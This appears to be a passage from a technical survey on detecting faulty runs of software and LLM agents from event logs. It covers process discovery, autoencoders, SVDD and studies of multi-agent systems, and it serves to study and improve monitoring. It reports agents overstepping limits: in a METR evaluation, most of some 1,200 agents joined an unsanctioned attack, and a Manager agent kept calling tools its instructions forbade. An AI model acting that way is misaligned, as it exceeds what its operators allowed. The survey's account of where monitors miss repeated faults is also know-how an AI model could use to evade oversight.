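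One of the alternatives, t-stide, also treated windows as mismatches if they were rare, making up less than 0.001% of the training data. It did consistently worse than the others. If every window that occurs once in the refund log counts as rare, all the windows in U, F and variant 3 become mismatches. Warrender and colleagues trained on normal data, in which rare windows were mostly unusual but legitimate. In a log that contains faults, a rare window is more likely to be part of a fault, so their result doesn't show whether treating rare windows as mismatches would work there.

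None of the other methods was clearly best. The false positive rate depended more on the program than on the method, and it was highest for sendmail and one of the lpr data sets. A trace often had around a thousand system calls, so even one false alarm per thousand windows would mean about one alarm per trace. Warrender and colleagues decided how much training data each program needed by adding traces until new windows appeared less than once in ten traces. This resembles the Good-Turing estimate, but for windows instead of whole variants.

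### Discovering a process model from the log

Process discovery builds a process model from a log. An operator can then check runs against that model with token replay or alignments, just as they would with a model designed by hand. *Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs* (Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst, 2013) introduced the inductive miner, a widely used discovery algorithm.

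The miner starts from the directly-follows relation, the set of activity pairs in which the second occurs immediately after the first in some trace. For the refund log, the counts are:

| | then lookup | then policy | then refund | then reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 9 | 1 | – | – |
| lookup | – | 9 | 1 | – |
| policy | 1 | – | 6 | 3 |
| refund | – | – | – | 7 |

It then looks for a cut, a division of the activities into groups so that the pairs between the groups fit one of four patterns: a choice, a sequence, activities in parallel, or a loop. It splits every trace along the cut and repeats the procedure on each part.

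In the refund log, the miner finds a sequence first. Nothing leads back to the reading, and nothing follows the reply. The lookup and the policy check each follow the other in some run, so they have to stay in one group. This gives four groups in order: read, then lookup and policy, then refund, then reply. Splitting the ten traces along this cut leaves four smaller logs:

| Group | Traces after the split | Result |
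|---|---|---|
| read | read (10) | a single step |
| lookup and policy | lookup, policy (9); policy, lookup (1) | two steps in parallel |
| refund | refund (7); empty (3) | an optional step |
| reply | reply (10) | a single step |

The second group fits the parallel pattern because either activity can come first and either can come last. The three empty traces in the refund group come from the declined requests, so the miner adds a silent alternative to the refund. The resulting process tree has read first, then lookup and policy in either order, then a refund or nothing, then reply. As a Petri net, it accepts exactly the same four sequences as the net the designer drew in the railway section.

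Alignments therefore give runs U and F the same fitness as before, 1 and 0.875. With the discovered model, the operator can judge both runs correctly without a design or any labels. Only one run in the log has the policy check first, and in that run the agent paid a refund. The miner generalises from it and allows either order when the agent declines a refund too. Gold's result requires some restriction chosen in advance, and the miner's restriction to nested blocks happens to suit this process.

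If no cut fits, the basic miner falls back on a "flower model", which allows the activities in any order and any number of times. No run made of known activities can deviate from such a model, so it is useless for detection. Lu, Fahland and colleagues similarly report in *Detecting Deviating Behaviors without Models* that a single model discovered from a log with many variants almost always allows too much behaviour.

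They propose comparing the runs directly instead. Their method matches similar events across runs and marks an event as deviating if few other runs have a counterpart in a similar context. In some cases this was as accurate as checking against a precise model. However, it detects only additional events, so it would not report the missing policy check in run F.

### Contamination and the effect of filtering

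The discovered model accepts U only because of the single run of variant 3. Variant 3 is harmless in this example, but if the right policy depended on the type of order, an agent would have to look up the order first to avoid reading the wrong clause. Variant 3 and U would then both be faults, and the log would be contaminated. The ten sequences would be the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the log whether variant 3 is a fault.

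The basic inductive miner ignores frequencies, so one faulty run can change the model as much as a hundred can. If the tenth run had been a copy of F instead of variant 3, the miner would have made the policy check optional. F would then have a fitness of 1. The sequence (read, lookup, reply) would too, although it never occurs in the log. In that sequence, the agent turns a customer away without checking the policy.

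The usual remedy is to remove rare behaviour before discovering the model. If the operator drops every variant that occurs only once, this removes F in the contaminated log and restores the mandatory policy check. In the original log, it removes variant 3, and the new model requires the lookup to come before the policy check. The alignments then give these scores:

| | Fitness with variant 3 in the log | Fitness after filtering |
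|---|---|---|
| Variant 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Run U | 1 | 0.75 |
| Run F | 0.875 | 0.875 |

After filtering, the good run U looks more anomalous than the faulty run F, so any threshold that catches F also flags U. The filter uses only frequency, so it removes rare valid variants as well as rare faults.

In *Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs Containing Infrequent Behaviour*, Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst built a filter into the miner itself. It discards a directly-follows pair if the pair's count is less than k times the highest count among pairs that start with the same activity, where the user sets k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.2, the filter would discard (read, policy), (policy, lookup) and (lookup, refund), which are exactly the pairs that occur only in variant 3.

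But the extended miner applies the basic steps first and uses the filters only where those steps would produce a flower model. That never happens with the refund log, so variant 3 stays in the model. In a messier log, the filter might run and discard the same three pairs. Whether the model includes a rare variant can therefore depend on how tidy the other runs are, which is unrelated to whether the variant is acceptable. Leemans and colleagues mainly wanted a simple model of the most common paths, which they call the "highways" of the process, and the filter suits that purpose better than fault detection.

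### An autoencoder for whole traces

The autoencoder in the railway monitor used counts of mismatches with a design. Nolle and colleagues had no design, so they gave theirs the traces themselves. A neural network of this kind needs rows of numbers with a fixed length. They used one-hot encoding, in which each event becomes a group of digits with a 1 in the place reserved for its activity and 0 everywhere else. With the activities in the order read, lookup, policy, refund, reply, run F becomes:

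10000 01000 00010 00001 00000

The longest logged run has five events, so the last group is padding and the row has 25 numbers. Other attributes, such as the user who performed a step, get their own groups. A log with 10 activities, 20 users and up to 12 events per trace needs (10 + 20) × 12 = 360 numbers per row.

For the artificial logs, the autoencoder had two hidden layers, each half as wide as the row, which makes it hard to simply copy the input. The team also added random noise to each input, so the network had to recover the original row from a distorted one. Training reduces the average error over the whole log, so common patterns influence the network most and it usually reconstructs rare ones worse. The anomaly score, or reconstruction error, is the mean squared difference between the input and the output. A trace counts as anomalous if its error exceeds the threshold

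τ = α × (mean error over the training log)

A trained network is too complicated to work out by hand, but an extreme case is not. Suppose the network kept no information at all about the individual run. Its best output would then be the average of the training rows. The second event is a lookup in nine logged runs and a policy check in one, so the output there would be 0.9 for lookup and 0.1 for policy. A run with a lookup in that position has a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02, and a run with a policy check has 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The errors for all positions are:

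| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Variant 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| Variant 3 | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 3.51 |
| Run U | 0 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 4.71 |
| Run F | 0 | 0.02 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 3.31 |

Dividing the totals by 25 would give the mean squared errors without changing the order. The average total over the ten logged runs is 0.99, so α = 2 sets the threshold at 1.98. This flags U, F and variant 3, with U scoring highest. A real autoencoder keeps some information about each run, so it could learn, for example, that a reply in fourth place goes with an empty fifth place. But it would still have only one example of a policy check that comes first.

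The table also shows how to trace an alarm to a single event. Run F's error is largest at position 3, where the refund replaces the policy check. Errors can also show which attribute of an event is anomalous. In one of Nolle and colleagues' test traces, an employee called Craig creates a purchase request without permission. The error is 0.0969 for his name and 0.0013 for the activity, so the analyst can see that the anomaly is who performed the step.

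Skipped steps are harder to locate because every later event moves one position earlier. The autoencoder learns what belongs in each position, so it can report errors for correct events that have moved. Nolle and colleagues describe the method as very precise in finding the cause of an anomaly, but its F1 score was only 0.53 for identifying faulty events, compared with 0.95 for faulty traces. The score for events is lower partly because most events in a faulty trace are normal, so faulty events are rarer and harder to identify.

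The fixed row length also causes trouble with new behaviour. A refund run with six events would not fit into the network, and an activity that never occurred in training could not be encoded. Nolle and colleagues suggest adding spare padding for longer traces and an extra digit for anything unknown, and retraining regularly as the process changes.

### The faults and scores in the 2018 study

The 600 artificial logs came from six process models, one for a simplified purchasing process and five generated at random, with between 6 and 39 variants each. The team assigned users to the activities of each model in ten different ways. For each assignment they generated ten training logs, with faults in 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the traces. Each training log had 12,500 traces, and a separate test log had 2,500.

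A program created the faults by altering normal traces. It could skip a necessary activity, swap two consecutive events, repeat an activity, assign a step to a user who lacked permission, or break a rule that the same user must perform two particular steps. The 100 "real-life" logs used loan application data from two public competitions, in 2012 and 2017. These had no user column, so the team injected only the first three kinds of fault. The team treated the original traces as normal, although a real log may already contain faults.

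Each score below is the mean of two F1 scores, one for recognising faulty traces and one for recognising good ones. The scores are averaged over all levels of contamination.

| Method | Artificial | Loans 2012 | Loans 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| t-stide with users | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Likelihood graph | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
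| t-stide | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Naive algorithm | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Sampling algorithm | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Random guessing | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The t-stide versions use windows of four events. Böhmer and Rinderle-Ma's likelihood graph scores a run by the probability of its steps and attributes. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the data, and a hidden Markov model describes a process as random moves between unobserved states. The Naive and Sampling algorithms come from earlier work on anomalies in process logs. Sampling, which relies on conformance checking, worked only at low levels of contamination. The study did not test the inductive miner, so Sampling's poor result is not evidence of how that algorithm would have performed.

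Much of the autoencoder's lead on the artificial logs comes from the user column. Two of the five kinds of fault concern only users, so a method that reads only activities cannot detect them. When Nolle and colleagues added users to t-stide, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.83. On the loan logs, which have no users, plain t-stide scored within 0.04 of the autoencoder for 2012 and within 0.01 for 2017. These gaps are smaller than the spread between individual logs. Plain t-stide is also simpler than a neural network, since it only builds a frequency table of windows in one pass through the data.

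None of the methods needed labels for training, but choosing the thresholds may require them. The team chose α by an exhaustive search for the best setting, which normally needs labelled runs to score each setting, so an operator without labels could not repeat it. The team required one value of α for all the logs, which limits how closely it could fit any one of them. They also left out isolation forests, a popular kind of detector, because the user must state the level of contamination in advance.

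The test logs were also unlike ordinary operation. On the artificial logs, random guessing had an F1 of 0.62 for faulty traces and 0.25 for good ones. This is consistent with five out of six traces being faulty, with each of the five kinds of fault as common as a good trace. On that assumption, the autoencoder's average scores imply that it caught about 93% of the faulty traces and flagged about 13% of the good ones. These rates are rough because they come from averages over many logs. If they held where 1% of runs are faulty, about one alarm in 15 would be real.

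Even that false positive rate is weak evidence about runs like U. With at most 39 variants and thousands of good traces in most training logs, nearly every good test trace repeated a known sequence of activities, though sometimes with a new combination of users. The study did not separately measure the false positive rate for legitimate sequences absent from the training data.

### When faults are common

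Nolle and colleagues had suspected in an earlier version of their work that very frequent faults would mislead the autoencoder. They changed their minds when it still performed well with faults in every training trace. They explain that most of a faulty trace is normal, so a network can learn the right behaviour by combining the intact parts of many traces. In the artificial logs, faults that concern only users also leave the order of activities unchanged, so if all five kinds of fault were equally common, about 40% of the traces in a fully contaminated log still had a valid sequence.

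However, the injected faults varied at random, which makes the task much easier. Suppose 100 refund runs should all follow variant 1, but each loses one of its five steps at random. Every run is faulty, but each step still appears in about 80 of them, so the correct sequence is easy to recover. If all 100 runs lose the policy check instead, the log contains no evidence that the check belongs there, and a run that included it would be the anomaly. The share of faulty runs is 100% in both cases, so it does not determine on its own whether a method will work. How often the same fault repeats matters at least as much. Lu and colleagues also found that frequent deviations that followed a pattern were harder to distinguish from normal behaviour.

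Repeated faults are a particular concern with software agents because copies of one agent share a model and a prompt. They can all respond to the same situation in the same wrong way, whereas a large company's employees may make many different mistakes. In a brief independent investigation in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined one unsanctioned attack during a cybersecurity evaluation.

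Treating rare runs as faulty can also mislead an evaluation. In *Kernel Based Sequential Data Anomaly Detection in Business Process Event Logs*, Sureka (2015) analysed an unlabelled log of 46,616 computer incidents at a bank. His method scored each incident by how much its sequence of events differed from the others, and in one setting 21 incidents scored more than five standard deviations above the mean. To validate the results, he compared the flagged incidents with the infrequent variants found by a process mining tool. This comparison can confirm that the incidents were unusual, but not that anything went wrong in them. In one flagged sequence, the only two events were somebody recording the cause of the incident and closing it.

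### Later findings

Some later research automates the choice of a threshold. *Anomaly Correction of Business Processes Using Transformer Autoencoder* (2024) describes heuristics that do this for the neural network BINet. Other researchers allow some labels. Vitale and colleagues cite WAKE, a detector that combines a pre-trained autoencoder with weak supervision, which means learning from limited or imprecise labels. Autoencoders have also reappeared in detectors for multi-agent LLM systems, where they work on summaries of whole runs.

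The evidence is mixed on whether removing faults from the training data helps. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) tested this in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* with four simple unsupervised models, including an isolation forest and a detector that looks for words absent from the training data. Clean training data did not improve these models' results, although it did help supervised models in the same experiments. The data were messages that software writes as it runs, rather than process traces, so the finding may not apply to a method like the inductive miner, where a single faulty run can change the model.

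*A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) compared several unsupervised methods on similar logs. Its new method scored best on every data set, but all the methods did poorly on the BGL data set. The paper suggests this was because the anomalies there closely resembled normal log lines. More training data consistently helped on only one data set, which came from industry.

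## A coffee-shop order system: process mining applied to LLM agents

Before LLM agents existed, many companies used scripted bots for office work, a technique known as robotic process automation. The bots click and type in ordinary software as an employee would. *Bot Log Mining* (Egger, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2020) combines the bots' logs with the logs of the business processes they serve.

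The paper's example is a monthly payroll in which a bot opens a spreadsheet, adds up the working hours and saves the file. If the spreadsheet often fails to open, the payroll log shows failed calculations, but the cause is recorded only in the bot's log, which doesn't show the effect on the payroll. The method joins the two logs through a shared value, such as a document number. For each activity, it then calculates the share of attempts that failed and how much longer the process takes to finish after a failure than after a success. If payrolls need another 7 hours on average after a failed opening and 2 hours after a successful one, the extra time is 5 hours.

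Both measures rely on the bot recording whether it succeeded or failed. A bot that adds up the wrong column records three successes, so the measures do not detect silent failures. However, Egger and colleagues note that bots follow the rules in their code, so an operator can work out from the script which sequences are possible. An LLM agent chooses its own steps, so an unexpected sequence may be a fault or a sensible response to an unusual request.

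### The coffee shop's event log

Vu and colleagues built the simulated coffee shop that produced the espresso order in the first section. It has four agents, for orders, inventory, drinks and customer service, all running on GPT-4.1. Their event data model extends XES, a standard format for event logs, to record when an agent calls a model, executes a tool or transfers work to another agent. Each event can include details such as the tool's arguments, the number of tokens, an error message and the model's stated reasoning.

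The model treats everything inside one LLM call as a single event. With LLMs that provide no reasoning text, an analyst can see that an agent deviated but not why. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a detailed agent log may not contain enough evidence to support a given conclusion.

A run in this log is a whole conversation, and the data model treats every message in it as part of the customer's first request. If a customer gets an espresso and then orders a cake for a friend, the trace contains two orders, and a detector could misclassify the second as a needless repetition.

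Eighteen practitioners, mostly consultants, architects and managers, generated the log by interacting with the agents for an hour. It contains 371 runs, including failures that the researchers deliberately induced, such as hallucinations and loops. The log therefore can't show how often such failures occur in practice. It also doesn't suit a detector that assumes faults are rare, unless the researchers induced only a few.

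Process discovery turned the runs into a map of the directly-follows relation. These are some of its counts:

| Step or hand-off | Count |
|---|---|
| Order Agent processes an order | 348 |
| Order Agent hands over to Inventory Agent | 191 |
| Order Agent hands over to Customer Service Agent | 66 |
| Inventory Agent checks the stock | 249 |
| Inventory Agent hands over to Barista Agent | 180 |

The map gives a manager an overview that would take a long time to get by reading 371 conversations. The Inventory Agent received 191 hand-offs from the Order Agent and passed on 180. The other 11 may have been orders for drinks that were out of stock, or orders that the agents lost, but the counts don't show which.

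The log also shows that the 371 runs used about 4.3 million tokens and cost $9.82, or less than 3 cents each. Vu and colleagues note that the Barista Agent used about a million tokens and the Customer Service Agent only 604,000, and suggest that such figures could show where human checks are worthwhile. But the totals partly reflect how much work each agent received. If the Customer Service Agent's only work was the 66 hand-offs in the table, it used about 9,200 tokens for each one, compared with about 5,200 for the Inventory Agent. Comparing the cost of similar runs is a better way to look for loops than comparing agents' totals.

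### Deviations and harm

Vu and colleagues then used conformance checking and describe three deviations. The Order Agent did not calculate the total. The Barista Agent skipped estimating the preparation time, then added a step that remakes an item.

Vu and colleagues constructed the whole scenario, so the specification presumably expresses their own idea of a correct order. They do not explain why each step was mandatory or link any deviation to an order that went wrong. An omitted total could mean that a customer paid the wrong amount, or it could be harmless if the order was for a single espresso and the total was its price. A remade drink may be a waste of milk or a good response to a complaint. The researchers suggest that conformance checking can reveal when agents put customer satisfaction ahead of compliance.

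The skipped estimate shows the difficulty best, because the paper treats it in two different ways. The conformance check counts it as a violation, but a separate comparison of similar orders presents it as an example of how agents vary. In that comparison, the Barista Agent estimated the time before preparing the drink in 13 runs and skipped the estimate in 4, and both groups of runs completed the order. A detector based on rarity might not flag the skip either, since it occurred in almost a quarter of these runs. The skip is a fault only if the shop needs the estimate, for example to tell customers how long they will wait.

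The study did not measure the false positive rate or any other aspect of detection performance. To do that, someone would have to check whether the customer in each of the 371 runs received the right drink at the right price. Vu and colleagues published the event log, so other researchers could still do this.

Vu and colleagues measured what the 18 practitioners thought of the dashboards, but acknowledge that they collected no objective measures of task accuracy or decision quality. Fourteen practitioners named the view of process variants among the most valuable insights, compared with eight for compliance, and 13 found the insights helpful or very helpful. Eleven of the 18 were beginners with AI or had no experience of it, and none had to make a real decision with the dashboards. The results support the claim that managers want to see how agents vary, but they are not evidence that managers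 can find faulty runs this way.

### Unusual paths and wrong answers

*COMPASS* (Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, 2025), a smaller study, compared an agent's paths with the quality of its answers. The agent answers questions about the semiconductor industry from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It has one tool that searches for an entity, one that describes the facts attached to it, and one that queries the database. The team ran 69 questions ten times each, for 690 runs.

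The agent sometimes went straight from a search to a query without looking at the facts in between. It did this 14% of the time in unsuccessful runs and 9% of the time in successful ones. The agent itself judged which runs were successful, so even this small difference is uncertain. An alarm for this shortcut would miss most of the failures and flag many good runs.

The team then changed the prompt to discourage the shortcut, and in a later version told the agent to alternate between exploring the graph and querying it. To measure quality, they compared the results of the agent's queries with those of reference queries. The F1 scores below are grouped by the number of links in the graph that a question requires the agent to follow:

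| Links | Original prompt | Restricted steps | Alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Four | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Both new prompts improved the agent's answers to the easier questions and worsened its answers to the hardest ones. Dorsch and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed steps, which made the agent more reliable but more rigid. The differences are small, and the first new prompt also told the agent about its limit of ten cycles, so the path rules may not explain all of the change. If their explanation is right, a detector that learned the usual path on easy questions would tend to flag good runs on hard ones.

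### The same input 290 times

In the coffee shop, two runs may differ because the customers wanted different things. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ruled this out by giving a simple calculator built from LLM agents the same input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5, 290 times. A Decomposer agent breaks expressions into steps, a Calculator agent has tools for arithmetic, and a Manager agent delegates the work. The Manager's instructions forbid it to call tools.

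The team named each activity in the event log after both the agent and the tool, as in "Calculator: addition", because "addition" alone would not show which agent did the work. They then summarised the log in two ways. Process discovery, with an algorithm called the heuristics miner, produced a map of which calls followed which and how often. Causal discovery used the times of the calls to estimate which calls depended on others. Its diagram shows a gateway wherever paths divide. A run takes one branch after an "exclusive or" gateway and all branches after an "and" gateway.

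The map showed that the Calculator sometimes called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the input had none. The logs showed that the LLM had put parentheses around parts of the expression for no apparent reason. More seriously, the causal diagram showed that the Manager did arithmetic itself in most of the runs.

A detector that treats common behaviour as normal would have accepted the Manager's calls and might have flagged the runs in which the Manager delegated properly. These calls are a real example of a repeated fault, and collecting more runs would not have made it rarer.

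The developers first tried to stop the Manager from calling tools by giving it an explicitly empty tool list, but it still called some. They then rewrote the task and the Manager's description to forbid tool use more strictly, and after that only the Calculator called tools.

### Intended and unintended variation

Fournier and colleagues distinguish decision points, where the specification includes an instruction to choose between branches, from variation points, where the agents take different branches without such an instruction. An LLM agent's specification is mostly a prompt, so the team asked an LLM to search it for an instruction that matched the branching.

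Fournier and colleagues tested this on one gateway, where either the Calculator or the Manager did the addition after the Calculator divided. They gave the LLM this rule along with the application's code and prompts. In its answer, the LLM attributed the rule to a sentence that prescribes the order of operations (multiplication, division, addition, subtraction), which would make the gateway a decision point. When they read the answer, they noticed that this sentence explains only why addition comes after division and does not provide for two different agents doing the addition. This was the only reported test of the automatic step, and a person had to correct the answer.

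Even a run that matches the specification may be bad, because the specification can be wrong. Taken literally, the prescribed order puts addition before subtraction, so 5 − 2 + 1 becomes 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 4. An agent that subtracted first would violate its instructions but answer correctly. The experiment could not expose this problem because it used only one formula, for which the prescribed order works. Fournier and colleagues also do not report how many of the 290 runs reached the right result, so the study does not show which variations affected the answer.

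The distinction is still useful for legitimate unseen sequences, because a developer can judge a branching point once instead of every variant. In the model discovered from the refund log, runs can differ in the order of the lookup and the policy check, and in whether the agent pays. The agent's prompt presumably explains when to pay, so the optional refund is a decision point. If the prompt does not mention the order of the two checks, the order is a variation point, and the developer has to decide whether it matters. A developer who decides that it does not matter also accepts run U, which nobody has seen yet. Run F still stands out because it skips one of the checks.

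The judgement is harder if a copy of run F in the log has made the policy check optional in the discovered model. The LLM in the calculator study had to find an instruction that matched a branch, so it could fail to find one both when the prompt rules out the branch and when the prompt doesn't mention it. Skipping the policy check and changing the order of the checks could then both look like unintended variation. Searching also for instructions that contradict a branch would help, but if the prompt contains no relevant instruction, only somebody who knows the purpose of the step can decide.

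### How many runs are enough

A developer can only judge a branch that has appeared in the log. To be 95% confident that n independent runs include a branch that a share p of runs takes, Fournier and colleagues require

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

For a branch that 1% of runs take, n must be at least 299. For run U, which has a chance of about 3%, n must be at least 99, but the refund log has only ten runs.

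The runs also have to reach the gateway, and only 122 of the 290 calculator runs reached the one the team studied. The team estimated that looking for 1% branches there would take another 418 calculator runs, which they considered unnecessary for a toy example. If an agent had 50 branches that each occurred in 1% of runs, about two or three of them would still be missing on average after 299 runs.

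Repeating one input also doesn't show how the system behaves on other inputs. Calculating 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5 doesn't require evaluating parentheses, so a detector trained only on runs of that calculation would flag the correct handling of (1 + 2) × 3. Fournier and colleagues list multiple inputs as future work.

A person can also supply the missing judgement by looking at results instead of paths. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups similar final answers, and the user then picks the desirable group. Its example is a system that decides on access requests. The system's 98 answers formed one group of 58, one of 37 that apologised and refused, and three groups with a single answer each. The user chose the group of 58. This takes far less work than labelling 98 runs, but it assumes that every answer in a group should be judged the same way. The analysis also treated the three single answers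 as negligible, although an operator looking for rare failures would want to read those first.

### Commercial monitoring

SAP and Google both describe products for monitoring agents, and the details here come from the vendors themselves. SAP's architecture guide describes a planned connector that turns agents' traces into event logs for its process mining software, Signavio, where customers can check conformance and track costs. As of July 2026, the connector was not yet generally available, and SAP intended it for agents built with Joule Studio 2.0. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service, available on request, with three layers. The first uses simple statistical and machine learning models to pick out unusual sessions, the second assesses whether each one is a threat and explains the verdict, and the third examines individual tool calls. The service analyses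 logs separately from the running agent, so it does not slow the agent down, but an alarm may come after a payment has gone through. Neither vendor's description includes a false positive rate or any other measure of accuracy.

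## Multi-agent LLM systems: comparing summaries of whole runs

When several LLM agents work on one task, a run can contain dozens of calls to models and tools, and two good runs may follow very different sequences of steps. Some detectors therefore ignore the exact sequence and reduce each run to a list of numbers, such as its duration and its counts of steps, tokens and repeated calls. Others use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both kinds of detector then measure how far a new run's numbers are from those of normal runs.

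### The refund runs as points

One simple summary is a count of how often each activity occurs in a run. The table shows these counts for the refund agent and adds two runs from earlier sections, one that pays before it checks the policy and one that harmlessly retries the lookup twice.

| | read | lookup | policy | refund | reply | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants 1 and 3 (7 runs) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
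| Variant 2 (3 runs) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Run U | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Run F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Policy check after the refund | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Lookup retried twice | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.06 |

Each row is a point in a five-dimensional space. Run U has the same counts as variant 2, so a detector that uses these counts accepts it even though its order of steps is new. Run F stands out because it has no policy check, while every normal run has one. However, the detector misses the late policy check because the counts match variant 1, and the harmless retries lie farther from the normal runs than run F does.

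The result also depends on which numbers go into the summary. If the summary contained only the number of steps and the number of different activities, run F would have 4 and 4, the same as variant 2, and the detector would accept it.

### The smallest sphere around normal runs

The distances in the table come from support vector data description (SVDD), a one-class method that looks for the smallest sphere around the normal runs. If xᵢ is the list of numbers for run i, a is the centre of the sphere and R is its radius, SVDD solves this problem:

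minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every run i

The number ξᵢ is 0 for a run inside the sphere. For a run outside, ξᵢ is the amount by which the run's squared distance from the centre exceeds R². The constant C sets the penalty for leaving runs outside. The method flags a new run if it is farther than R from the centre.

If C is large, the sphere has to contain all ten refund runs. They differ only in the refund column, so the centre has 0.5 there and 1 everywhere else, and the radius is 0.5. Run F differs from the centre by 1 in the policy column and 0.5 in the refund column, so its distance is √1.25, or about 1.12.

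With C = 0.15, the training objective is lower when the three declined requests are left outside the sphere, and run U then also raises an alarm. A low C limits the influence of faulty runs in the training data, but it can also exclude legitimate but less common behaviour.

The columns need rescaling first, or a difference of a few hundred tokens would outweigh a difference of one step. Many versions of SVDD also replace the ordinary distance with a kernel, a similarity function that allows boundaries other than a sphere.

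### A stock market assistant and a research assistant

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues tested SVDD and seven other methods on runs of two multi-agent systems. One, a stock market assistant, has three agents and nine tools. They gave it 525 questions, using every combination of three system prompts (vague, good and strict) and three LLMs. This makes 4,725 runs, which matches the sum of the paper's normal and anomalous runs, so the stated total of 4,275 is probably a misprint. The other, a research and writing assistant, has nine agents and six tools, and produced 894 runs from 112 requests.

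The team labelled the runs with a script that looked for drift, cycles and errors, all of which can occur in one run. Drift meant any departure from the path an expert had written down for that question. A run had a cycle if it called any agent or tool more than once, and an error if the log recorded an error status.

| | Stock market | Research and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,804 | 321 |
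| Anomalous | 2,921 | 573 |
| – with drift | 1,952 | 410 |
| – with cycles | 1,484 | 320 |
| – with errors | 1,245 | 285 |

These labels fit the paper's title poorly, because a run with a recorded error is not a silent failure in the usual sense. Pathak and colleagues list answers with missing details among silent failures, but the script does not check for them, so a run that takes the expected path but answers only half the question counts as normal.

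The labels also count legitimate variation as failure. If the expert wrote down the lookup before the policy check, run U would be labelled as drift, and a sensible retry would be labelled as a cycle. Flagging such runs would be scored as a correct detection, so the experiment cannot measure how often a detector raises false alarms on legitimate unseen sequences.

The team summarised each run with 16 features covering tokens, timing, the path, the prompts and the models. They used 70% of the runs for training and 15% each for validation and testing. Five methods were trained on runs labelled as normal or anomalous. SVDD and an isolation forest were trained only on normal runs. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats a run as anomalous if a few splits separate it from the rest. K-means used no labels. It groups similar runs, and the team flagged runs in small or sparse groups.

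The table gives the published accuracy. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall, which imply 271 normal and 438 anomalous test runs for the stock market assistant, and 49 normal and 86 anomalous runs for the other.

| Method | Learned from | Stock market: accuracy | False positives | Research: accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | both kinds | 98.0% | 0.4% | 94.8% | 12% |
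| Random forest | both kinds | 97.0% | 0.7% | 94.1% | 12% |
| Support vector machine | both kinds | 97.3% | 3.0% | 91.1% | 18% |
| Logistic regression | both kinds | 94.6% | 4.4% | 91.9% | 12% |
| Naive Bayes | both kinds | 88.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 6% |
| SVDD | normal runs | 96.5% | 3.3% | 89.6% | 24% |
| Isolation forest | normal runs | 89.1% | 23% | 88.9% | 16% |
| K-means | no labels | 85.3% | 31% | 83.0% | 14% |
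| Flagging every run | – | 61.8% | 100% | 63.7% | 100% |

Only 38% of the stock market runs and 36% of the research runs were normal, so a detector that flags every run would be right more than 60% of the time. The headline figure of 98% came from XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, which an operator could not train without labelled failures. SVDD came close to that figure on the stock market assistant but flagged 12 of the 49 normal research runs. If 1% of runs were faulty and these rates held, SVDD would raise three or four false alarms for each faulty run it caught on the stock market assistant, and about 25 on the research assistant.

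Even SVDD may have needed labelled failures. The team chose each method's settings by searching on the validation set, and if that search scored the settings by how well they separated normal runs from anomalous ones, it used labels for both. The team also ran each stock market question nine times and does not mention keeping all nine runs in the same part of the split, so the training data probably included other runs of the same question for many of the test runs.

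The labelling script also makes the task easier. The most influential features included the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. If the total is larger, at least one step was repeated, which is almost the script's definition of a cycle. About half of the anomalous stock market runs had cycles. An operator could find these by running the script's rule directly, without training a model.

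SVDD missed 16 of the 438 anomalous stock market runs, and XGBoost missed 13 of those 16. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs tended to take short, wrong paths without repeating anything or causing an error, so their summaries looked normal. Of the anomalous runs, these most resemble silent failures.

Pathak and colleagues suggest that the remaining mistakes reflect ambiguous runs. They claim that both XGBoost and SVDD exceed the agreement between their two annotators, reported as 97.6% for the stock market runs and 80.6% for the research runs. However, SVDD's accuracy on the stock market runs is 96.5%, which is below the annotators' figure. The agreement figures are also not comparable with accuracy, because they are Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. If the annotators marked similar shares of runs as anomalous, they agreed on about 99% of the stock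 market runs and 91% of the research runs, and SVDD's accuracy is lower in both cases. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) note in *MAADBench* that neither data set is public, so other researchers cannot yet examine the disputed runs.

### One summary for each agent

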